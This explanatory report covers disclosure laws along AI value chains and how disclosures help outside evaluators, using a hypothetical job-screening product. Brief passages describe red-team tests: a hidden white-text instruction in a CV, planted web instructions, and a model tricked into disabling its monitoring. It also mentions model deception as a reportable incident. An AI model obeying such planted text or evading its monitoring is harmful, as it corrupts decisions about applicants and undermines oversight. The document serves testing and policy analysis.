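# Transparency requirements in AI value chains and their use in independent evaluation and red-teaming

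## AI value chains and the uses of disclosure

An AI value chain is the set of firms and components that together produce an AI product in use, including the training data, model, host, tools and the organisation that finally uses the product. Few firms make such a product alone. One trains a model, another runs it on its computers, and a third adapts it to a line of work and sells the result. Disclosure is the information these firms give about their own part, by law or by choice, to the public, a business partner, an authority or an outside tester. The European Union and some US states now require some of this disclosure. Lawmakers hope it will let outsiders tell whether a product is as safe as its makers claim, but whether it does depends on what testers can do with the information.

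### The firms and the product

A developer is a firm that trains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. A system builder makes a product using someone else's model, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the EU AI Act's list of definitions, the developer is the "provider" of the model and the system builder is a "downstream provider".

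AI value chains include many more organisations than these three. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 actors, including chip makers, cloud companies, data vendors, investors, universities and regulators. They describe the result as a network rather than a line. A cloud company may also train models and sell applications, and data from users often flows back to the developers.

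In a hypothetical example, an employer receives more job applications than its staff can read and buys a product to screen them. The system builder that sells the product rents a general-purpose model through a cloud host instead of training one from scratch. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) on past hiring records bought from a data vendor. It also lets the model call a web-search service, for example to look up an applicant's former employers. The product scores each application, and the recruiters read the highest-scoring ones.

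Six firms contribute to that score. The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes scenarios that also include a cloud host, fine-tuning on outside data and calls to a search engine. In such a chain, the system builder has a contract with the cloud host but may have none with the developer whose model it depends on.

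### What a test is a test of

A test result means little unless the reader knows whether the tester examined the model or the whole system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, and that a system is the model plus further components, including an interface. The European Commission draws a similar line for AI agents. It treats an interface as a system component, so an agent that has one is normally a system that contains a model. In the screening product, the scoring instructions and the search call belong to the system. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the product runs on a model that the developer has never tested.

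Official texts are vaguer than this. In academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and only 43 of an AI model, and many of them do not clearly separate the two. Courts and regulators have still had to distinguish them. A Chinese court convicted the makers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the system because components outside the model had elicited the content. A tester who examined only the model might well have missed the problem. Italy's data protection authority faced the reverse problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data in its training set. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, but the data may have stayed inside the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

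The terms used for testing also need careful definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technologies and claims that ends in assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) uses a US executive order's definition of red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, usually by a team that adopts an adversary's methods.

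An evaluator of the screening product might submit a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. A red team might use white text to hide an instruction in a CV to award full marks. An auditor might start from the system builder's claim that it checks every update for bias, ask for the records of those checks, and give a reasoned conclusion on whether the claim is true. But Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on.

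### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, gave the underlying difficulty a name. The "accountability horizon" is the point in a chain beyond which a given actor cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn. Past that second step it may know nothing. For the screening product the blind spots could look like this:

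| Firm | What it contributes | What it may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The general-purpose model | That anyone scores job applicants with it |
| Cloud host | Computing power and the connection to the model | What the employer does with the scores |
| Data vendor | Past hiring records | Which model learns from them, and for which jobs |
| Web-search service | Current web pages | That its results affect hiring |
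| System builder | Fine-tuning, instructions, interface | What data the developer trained the model on |
| Employer | The applications and the final decision | Whose model it is, or that the product searches the web |

The row for the search service describes a plausible case. Schnurr points out that an AI system connects to such a service only while the system is running, so the service's operator may not know that it supplies a "high-risk" system, the AI Act's class for uses such as hiring that are subject to stricter rules.

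Risk assessment is affected most, because judging the risk of the screening product requires knowing both how the model was developed and how the employer uses it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many chains no single actor knows enough about both. Faults still pass down the chain. If a face-recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, every application built on it inherits the weakness, and the downstream firms may notice only when something odd happens. Good results for each component also do not ensure a good result for the whole system. One supplier may have tested its component against careless users and another against determined attackers, and a statistical guarantee that holds for each component alone may fail once a builder combines them.

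System prompts, the standing instructions that a firm gives a model before any user input, are an example of this. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt and can see only its own, although the prompts together shape what the model does. The developer might instruct the model to be encouraging, and the system builder might instruct it to be strict about gaps in employment. Neither would know how the two instructions combine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that some risks arise only when several firms' technologies interact, and become apparent only in use. It also suggests that firms may withhold information from each other for reasons of commercial confidentiality.

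The horizon is a concept, and Cobbe, Veale and Singh did not measure how far along the chain firms can see. The map by Cen and colleagues offers some indirect support. It shows, for example, that ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and two-step links like this are easy to miss. But the researchers started from 36 large developers and relied on news stories, press releases and company blogs, so the map lacks private deals and is most detailed near the big developers. Public documents help least at the other end of the chain, where an employer might be using a screening tool.

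### What disclosure gives an evaluator

Goodman's report, written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration after more than 1,400 public comments, describes accountability as a chain in which disclosures, documentation and access inform evaluations, and evaluations contribute to consequences such as liability, regulation and customers' choices. Disclosure can show evaluators what there is to test, state claims that outsiders can check, supply details that make the tests stronger, and tie the results to a named version in use.

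Evaluators can plan tests only for components they know about. From outside, they see only that the screening product takes in an application and returns a score. Once the system builder discloses the search call, an evaluator can plant flattering instructions on a web page that the product is likely to fetch and see whether the score changes. An evaluator who knows about the bought hiring records can test whether the product favours people who resemble those whom earlier employers hired. A list of components is only partly useful, though. Cobbe and colleagues warn that documents about a single model or dataset are of limited help when the missing knowledge concerns the connections between firms, so useful disclosure also states what each component passes to the others.

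Claims are useful to evaluators when they are specific enough to test. An evaluator can test whether "equally qualified men and women score within two points of each other", but not whether "we take fairness seriously". In Goodman's hiring example, an employer may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. An evaluator can check this if the data vendor states which years, countries and occupations its records cover. Relying on claims alone is risky because the firm chooses which ones to make, so Goodman also allows for audits that measure a system against outside criteria, regardless of what its maker has claimed.

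Details of a developer's earlier tests help outside evaluators avoid repeating work and decide what to test next. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a developer's own evaluations or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. If a developer discloses that it tested the model's resistance to hidden instructions only in English and with web search switched off, an outside red team knows to try French CVs and live search results first. Some details strengthen a test only if evaluators also have access to the model. In a comment that Goodman cites, the evaluation group ARC argued that auditors need the means to simulate an attacker who has stolen the model.

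An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to come with explicit conditions of validity and to lapse when they no longer hold. For the screening product, those conditions would include the version of the developer's model, the date of the fine-tuning, the text of the instructions and whether search was on. If the cloud host replaces the model with a newer one under the same name, the employer has a report on a product that no longer exists. Schnurr observes that fine-tuning may happen once, while the sources that a system consults as it runs may change constantly. Web sources are harder to specify because the web has no version number, but the evaluator can give the date of the test and state that the findings depend on the search results returned that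 day.

### Trust but verify

The best-known argument for combining disclosure with outside testing comes from California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, and asked three scholars for advice on an alternative. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the resulting principles under the motto "trust but verify".

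"Trust" means that policy should draw on what developers know about their models, which is more than anyone else knows, and get them to publish it. There are two reasons to "verify". First, developers may not be honest. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that someone independent has to check what an industry says. Second, even candid developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not adequately understand the risks of such a new and quickly adopted technology on their own. Outside evaluators add to that knowledge. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. They come from places and professions that developers' staff do not, and they have no commercial ties to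 the developer.

The accountability horizon gives a stronger reason for this second part than the paper itself does. The paper attributes the developer's ignorance mainly to the novelty and speed of the technology, so the problem might ease with time. But in the screening example, the developer does not know how its model ranks nurses for a hospital because it has never heard of the hospital, and more experience in training models will not change that.

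The tobacco case supports verification, but less strongly than it first appears. Independent researchers had tied smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, yet American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, and the first was a single mild line. The outside evidence had little effect for years, which suggests that verification does little good until Goodman's last link, consequences, is in place.

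People who agree on verification still differ over who should receive the information. Bommasani and colleagues would often put the public first, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms before governments do. Brundage and colleagues would, in effect, have an auditor examine the records and give the public the auditor's conclusion, because many of the details that matter are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them. An employer choosing a screening product could use either arrangement, but a rejected applicant has no auditor to ask and depends on what is public.

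### Confidence that disclosure has not earned

Goodman defines AI assurance as the product of practices that can provide "justified confidence" that a system works as claimed. Critics worry that disclosure may create unjustified confidence, and they have described several ways this could happen.

Readers may mistake the existence of a test for a good result. Bommasani and colleagues favour publishing tests done before release, but concede that people may take them as assurances of safety, so they want developers to state how long outside testers had, how deep their access went and who paid them. It is also possible that nobody will understand what a firm has published. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's argument that transparency is not enough for accountability, in part because someone has to make sense of the output. *A relationship and not a thing*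 (2022) goes further, arguing that disclosing how an algorithm works does not make anyone accountable unless the people it affects have a formal way to demand changes.

Cobbe and colleagues raise the possibility most specific to value chains. They objected that the draft AI Act could hold a firm several steps downstream responsible for how someone else had trained a model. Such a firm could not honestly vouch for the training, but would have a reason to pretend it could. The final Act places duties on developers too, and Article 25 requires suppliers to high-risk systems to agree in writing what information they will provide. Downstream firms could still be tempted to pretend. A system builder under pressure to reassure an employer can copy the developer's general statement about bias into its own brochure, and the employer can file the brochure as proof of care, even though nobody has tested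 the fine-tuned model on job applications.

If the critics are right, more disclosure would make buyers and regulators more trusting, but outsiders would find no more faults than before and firms would fix no more of them. If the Californian argument is right, evaluators would use disclosures to choose what to test and to expose false claims, and firms would change their products as a result.

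## What the law makes model developers disclose

The developer whose model is used in the screening product may have to provide documents under five laws. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53, on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and AB 2013, on training data, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the information goes to the public, authorities or business partners, so an independent evaluator usually has to work from what is public or find a recipient who is willing and allowed to share.

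### The European documentation file

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to system builders who use it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum information for system builders.

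A system builder should learn from the Annex XII information what tasks the model is for, which uses the developer forbids, how the model connects to other software and how long an input it accepts. The builder should also learn what types of data the developer used and where they came from. The Annex XI file contains much of the same information, plus the reasons for the main design choices, the methods for selecting data and detecting bias in it, and the computing power and energy used in training.

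The Model Documentation Form, in the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, combines the two lists. The chapter is part of the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Each field is marked for system builders, the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor of general-purpose models) or national authorities. Developers that sign the Code give system builders their fields by default. They disclose the authorities' fields only when the AI Office requests them, stating its legal basis and purpose, and only as far as its task strictly requires. These restricted fields include the design rationale, the bias checks and the figures for computing and energy. The form gives the model's size as a broad range for system builders and as a more exact parameter count for authorities.

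An evaluator hired by the system builder could use the documentation the developer gives the builder to decide what to check. If almost all the training text came from American websites, the evaluator can submit CVs that list Polish or Nigerian universities. If the developer's use policy forbids fully automated hiring decisions, the evaluator can check whether recruiters ever read the low-scoring applications. The builder would first have to arrange for the evaluator to see the documentation, because the Act binds recipients to confidentiality.

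Test results are the main gap in what system builders receive. Article 53 requires the developer's file for the authorities to include the results of its evaluations, but Annex XII does not list them, so a builder that wants to know how the model did on tests for bias has to ask. Under the Code, the developer must then supply whatever the builder needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to meet the builder's own legal duties. It must do so within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, and may still protect trade secrets. The usefulness of the answer depends largely on how the request is worded, so an evaluator can help before any testing starts. A request for scores on employment tasks, by language and model version, is harder to answer vaguely than a general request for bias results.

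The developer also has to update the documentation when the model changes, and keep each old version until ten years after the model's release. This helps evaluators interpret test results for a version no longer in use, since they can match the test report to the documentation of the same date.

Two groups of models are exempt from most of these requirements. Free and open-source models, which anyone can download and examine, are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are among the most capable. A firm that substantially modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version, but it has to document only the modification. Commission guidelines set the threshold for a substantial modification at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The screening product's fine-tuning would use far less, so these rules don't require anyone to document the purchased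 hiring records.

### Adversarial testing and the Model Report

Annex XI has a second section for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that the Act presumes such risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The experts who chaired the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

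For these models the developer must describe its evaluation methods and results in detail. It must also describe, "where applicable", the measures it took for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The qualifier gives the developer little room to leave this out, because Article 55 separately requires it to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act entitles only the authorities to ask for this description, though it would probably be the most useful part of the file to an outside red team. The team could skip the attacks that the developer had tried thoroughly and focus on those the developer had tried once or never.

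Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must also give the AI Office two documents without being asked. One is a safety framework covering all their most capable models. It sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires, and an estimate of when the developer will build a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer has to finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Unlike most of these disclosures, the forecasts concern models that do not exist yet. They give an authority time to arrange testing. For example, if a developer expects a dangerous biological capability next spring, the authority can hire specialist testers in the autumn.

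The other document is the Model Report, in which the developer makes its case for releasing a particular model. It describes the model and its intended behaviour, how the developer identified and analysed each systemic risk, and which safeguards it applied. The developer must include any reports by independent external evaluators or explain why there are none. The Code has separate rules about evaluators' access. The developer must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Those conditions resemble the limits on validity that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach to their findings.

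For each relevant evaluation, the Report must include at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. These can help a sceptical reader spot a test that was too easy or a grader that counted evasive answers as safe, though five samples are too few to establish a failure rate.

The AI Office should have the Report by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to provide the full one. The public receives only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outside evaluators may never see the samples. A developer that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine any developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

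### Training content

The summary of training content is the only Article 53 document that every developer has to publish. Under the Commission's template, the developer gives the types and rough amounts of data, lists the main public and licensed datasets, and states whether it used its customers' data or text generated by other models. For material collected from the web, a large developer lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The developer also describes how it respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

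Evaluators can use the list of domains to guard against contamination, which occurs when a test's questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. If the site that hosts a popular test is on the list, the evaluator should write new questions. If the site is not on the list, the questions may still be in the training data, because a small site can fall outside the top tenth and other sites may have copied its pages.

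California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data on their websites. According to the official digest of state law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it applies to systems released since 1 January 2022 and made available to Californians, and again whenever a developer substantially modifies one. A court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes the documentation as a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses at least twelve listed topics. These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports.

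AB 2013 has no computing threshold and can apply to a firm that fine-tunes another company's model for a public product. It therefore covers parts of the value chain that the other American laws do not. If the screening product counts as a generative system available to Californians, its builder would have to disclose some information about the purchased hiring records. If the disclosed dates showed that the product was trained on hiring decisions from, for example, 2009 to 2015, an evaluator could test whether it undervalues occupations that have grown since.

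### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers far fewer companies. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

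SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A screening product that marks down women for career breaks is well outside this definition, so its evaluator will learn little from SB 53 disclosures beyond the underlying model's intended uses and restrictions.

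For evaluators who study catastrophic risks, the most important public document is the frontier AI framework. Large developers must publish one that describes their approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds they watch for, the safeguards they apply, their use of third parties to assess both, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using their models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They must also follow it, so the state can enforce the published thresholds as well as evaluators testing them. Evaluators can also compare successive versions to see whether a developer moved a threshold shortly before its next model would have crossed it.

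All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish with new models.

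SB 53 requires developers only to summarise the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement, and it does not require them to involve any. Bommasani and colleagues, whose principles the law follows, wanted developers to disclose the evaluators' time, access and funding. Under SB 53, a developer could write that two outside organisations had tested the model for dangerous biological knowledge, without saying whether they had two days or two months.

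The transparency report may also come too late for outsiders who test a model before release. It is due no later than the day the developer "deploys" the model, and under the law, giving access mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying. These testers may have to work from the framework and the previous model's report. The law requires no transparency report for a model that the developer never offers to third parties.

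Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. If a developer states that it removed the success rates of its cyberattack tests, for example, an evaluator learns that the rates exist and can then request them under a confidentiality agreement.

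Developers send two kinds of document only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public will see only anonymised annual totals of incidents, starting in 2027.

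The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Nobody therefore has to report it when a red team tricks a model into disabling its own monitoring, even though the finding is important. Outside evaluators can file reports with the state, as any member of the public can, but the office has to review only those from developers.

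### What California has still to decide

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., November 2026), sets out the choices that remain in carrying out SB 53. These include which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should triage incident reports.

The law uses computing power to decide which models it covers, but computing power is an imperfect sign of danger. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, though more would soon. The Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. California cannot adjust the threshold quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) recounts that legislators removed the Attorney General's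 rulemaking power from the final bill. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is hard at present because usually only the developer knows how much compute was used in training.

The amount of detail a framework must contain matters to evaluators. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a short, general answer might be enough to comply. For example, "We will delay release if the model gives significant help to bioterrorists" doesn't specify anything a tester can measure. If the developer instead committed to delaying release when novices using the model complete a set laboratory task twice as often as novices using a search engine, a tester could repeat the experiment. But the law also penalises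 developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer commitment. More detailed guidance from the state would weaken that incentive by making vague commitments risky too.

The law also leaves unclear when the deadline for reporting incidents starts. The 15 days run from when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law does not define the word, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to settle on their own definition. A developer could investigate for weeks before deciding that it had discovered an incident. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting and add mandatory independent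 testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a more basic criticism, which those recommendations partly support. It objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outside evaluators could also provide evidence of violations, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer reports that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with weapons, and an outside team gets past them on half its attempts, the Attorney General has grounds to investigate. The developer still has a defence if it made the false statement reasonably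 and in good faith. A careful outside test, sent to the developer with its methods and data, would make that defence harder to use if the developer repeated the claim in its next report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that largely rewrote it (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including the thresholds, the contents of the transparency report and the grounds for redaction. Some of the differences favour evaluators. A framework has to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which leaves less room for generalities. Developers have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably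 believe it did, so putting off a formal finding does not extend the deadline.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider requiring further information, including what developers learn after an incident, so it could fill gaps that California would need new legislation to fill. Large developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's running costs. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, which should at least show which companies accept that the law covers them.

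Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled largely on the other two laws, plus a yearly independent audit. Under the bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers have the same 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, but must report to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. They must also renew the ownership statement every year.

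Illinois will require large developers to publish a summary of the audit's findings and a redacted copy of the report, which neither California nor New York requires. They must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Evaluators could then collect every developer's figures automatically, track them from one model to the next and notice when a test disappears. But the law does not prescribe common names or units for the tests, so if two developers both report "biology evaluation: passed", evaluators may not be able to tell whether they ran the same test. The duties on frameworks and audits begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By then, large developers will have had frameworks under Californian law for two years.

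The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. All three laws impose them only on large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements. A heavily funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold and disclose nothing without facing these penalties.

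The three laws largely turn existing industry practices into legal requirements. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already begun to publish frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes more generally that stricter state bills failed while modest ones mirroring industry practice passed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Evaluators benefit because large developers can no longer withdraw a framework when it becomes inconvenient and can be penalized for misleading claims, but the laws do not ensure that the documents contain anything new.

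### Who receives what

| Law | The public | System builders | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Summary of training content; for the most capable models, sometimes summaries of the framework and Model Report | Permitted uses, technical needs, types and origins of data; more on request | Technical documentation on request; framework and Model Report for the most capable models |
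| California SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | Nothing separate | Incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework "in detail" and transparency report | Nothing separate | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal risks; owners and contacts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency report with machine-readable summaries; framework and redacted audit report from 2028 | Nothing separate | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report |
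| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets on twelve topics | Nothing separate | Nothing separate |

The American laws don't require developers to give system builders anything beyond what they publish, so the firm behind the screening product would have to rely on the developer's website or negotiate for more information in its contract. EU law requires developers to give system builders separate information, but it requires less public disclosure about risk. An evaluator of a product sold in both places could use the documentation the builder receives under EU law to understand the model, and the framework the developer publishes under California law to see what the developer has promised.

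### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Developers' two main legal objections to these duties are that disclosure may destroy trade secrets and that the state may be forcing companies to speak against their will. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised both when it sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First Amendment (free speech), the Fifth (government taking of property without compensation) and the Fourteenth (due process).

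In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law, responds to the trade-secret claim by pointing out that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from other people. But a company's choice of sources can be secret even if each source is public. CAIDP's stronger argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have as much to lose, were already working to comply. Either they can write a high-level summary without revealing anything valuable, or they have made their summaries too general to matter.

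Disclosure can conflict with trade secrecy because the details that would help evaluators improve a test are often the ones competitors want. A statement that the training data include "publicly available web pages" protects the developer's secrets but doesn't help evaluators. The laws handle this conflict differently. The EU sends sensitive material to recipients who must keep it confidential. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets from a public document if it explains the removal. AB 2013 has no such clause and relies on the summary being "high-level" to protect secrets, which makes it the easiest of these laws to challenge on trade-secret grounds.

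The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University usually defends free speech, which lends some weight to its support for the state on compelled speech. The institute argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. In its brief in the case, summarised in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it adds that developers act as gatekeepers of what people can know about systems that increasingly shape public debate.

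In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed. Loring (2026) stresses that the ruling concerned emergency relief and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). On 22 July, the Knight Institute and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed in support of California (Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae*). The appeal was still pending then, with a decision expected later in the year, and developers had to comply in the meantime.

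The grounds of the decision may matter more than who wins. If xAI won on trade secrets alone, SB 53 and similar laws would probably be safe, since they already allow redaction. A win on compelled speech could threaten them too. A dataset's origin is a fact about a product, but in a frontier framework a company must state which catastrophes it considers possible and how much risk it will accept. Judges tend to be warier of laws that make people state opinions.

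## How much developers disclose in practice

Researchers usually measure disclosure by drawing up a list of items and counting how many appear in each company's documents. Most counts so far describe 2025, when the European duties had only just begun and the American laws had not yet taken effect, so they mainly show what companies published voluntarily.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

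The best-known measure of disclosure is an annual scoring of large developers, led from Stanford. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Developers can earn a point, for example, by naming the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks.

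The researchers drew the indicators from academic work and two earlier editions, and outside reviewers checked them. The researchers also made many of the indicators stricter. For example, a developer used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

The researchers contacted 23 developers. Seven reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others that they thought too important to leave out. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

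The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but companies changed less than the drop since then suggests. Four companies were new to the list and averaged about 22. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost only five or six points on average, against a harder set of indicators. Still, seven of the nine scored lower, and some stopped publishing information they had published before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but released Llama 4 without one.

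Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, earning 15% of the points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data. IBM earned every point on data, which shows that full disclosure is possible. However, its model cost only about $10 million to build, and companies that spend far more may have more to protect.

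The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask for evidence. The pattern suggests that system builders can get more information by making it a condition of buying, although the sample is tiny and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling to businesses.

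### What an evaluator can find

Some of the indicators matter much more than others to someone planning a test.

| What the developer disclosed | Developers, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Names of outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
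| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 |

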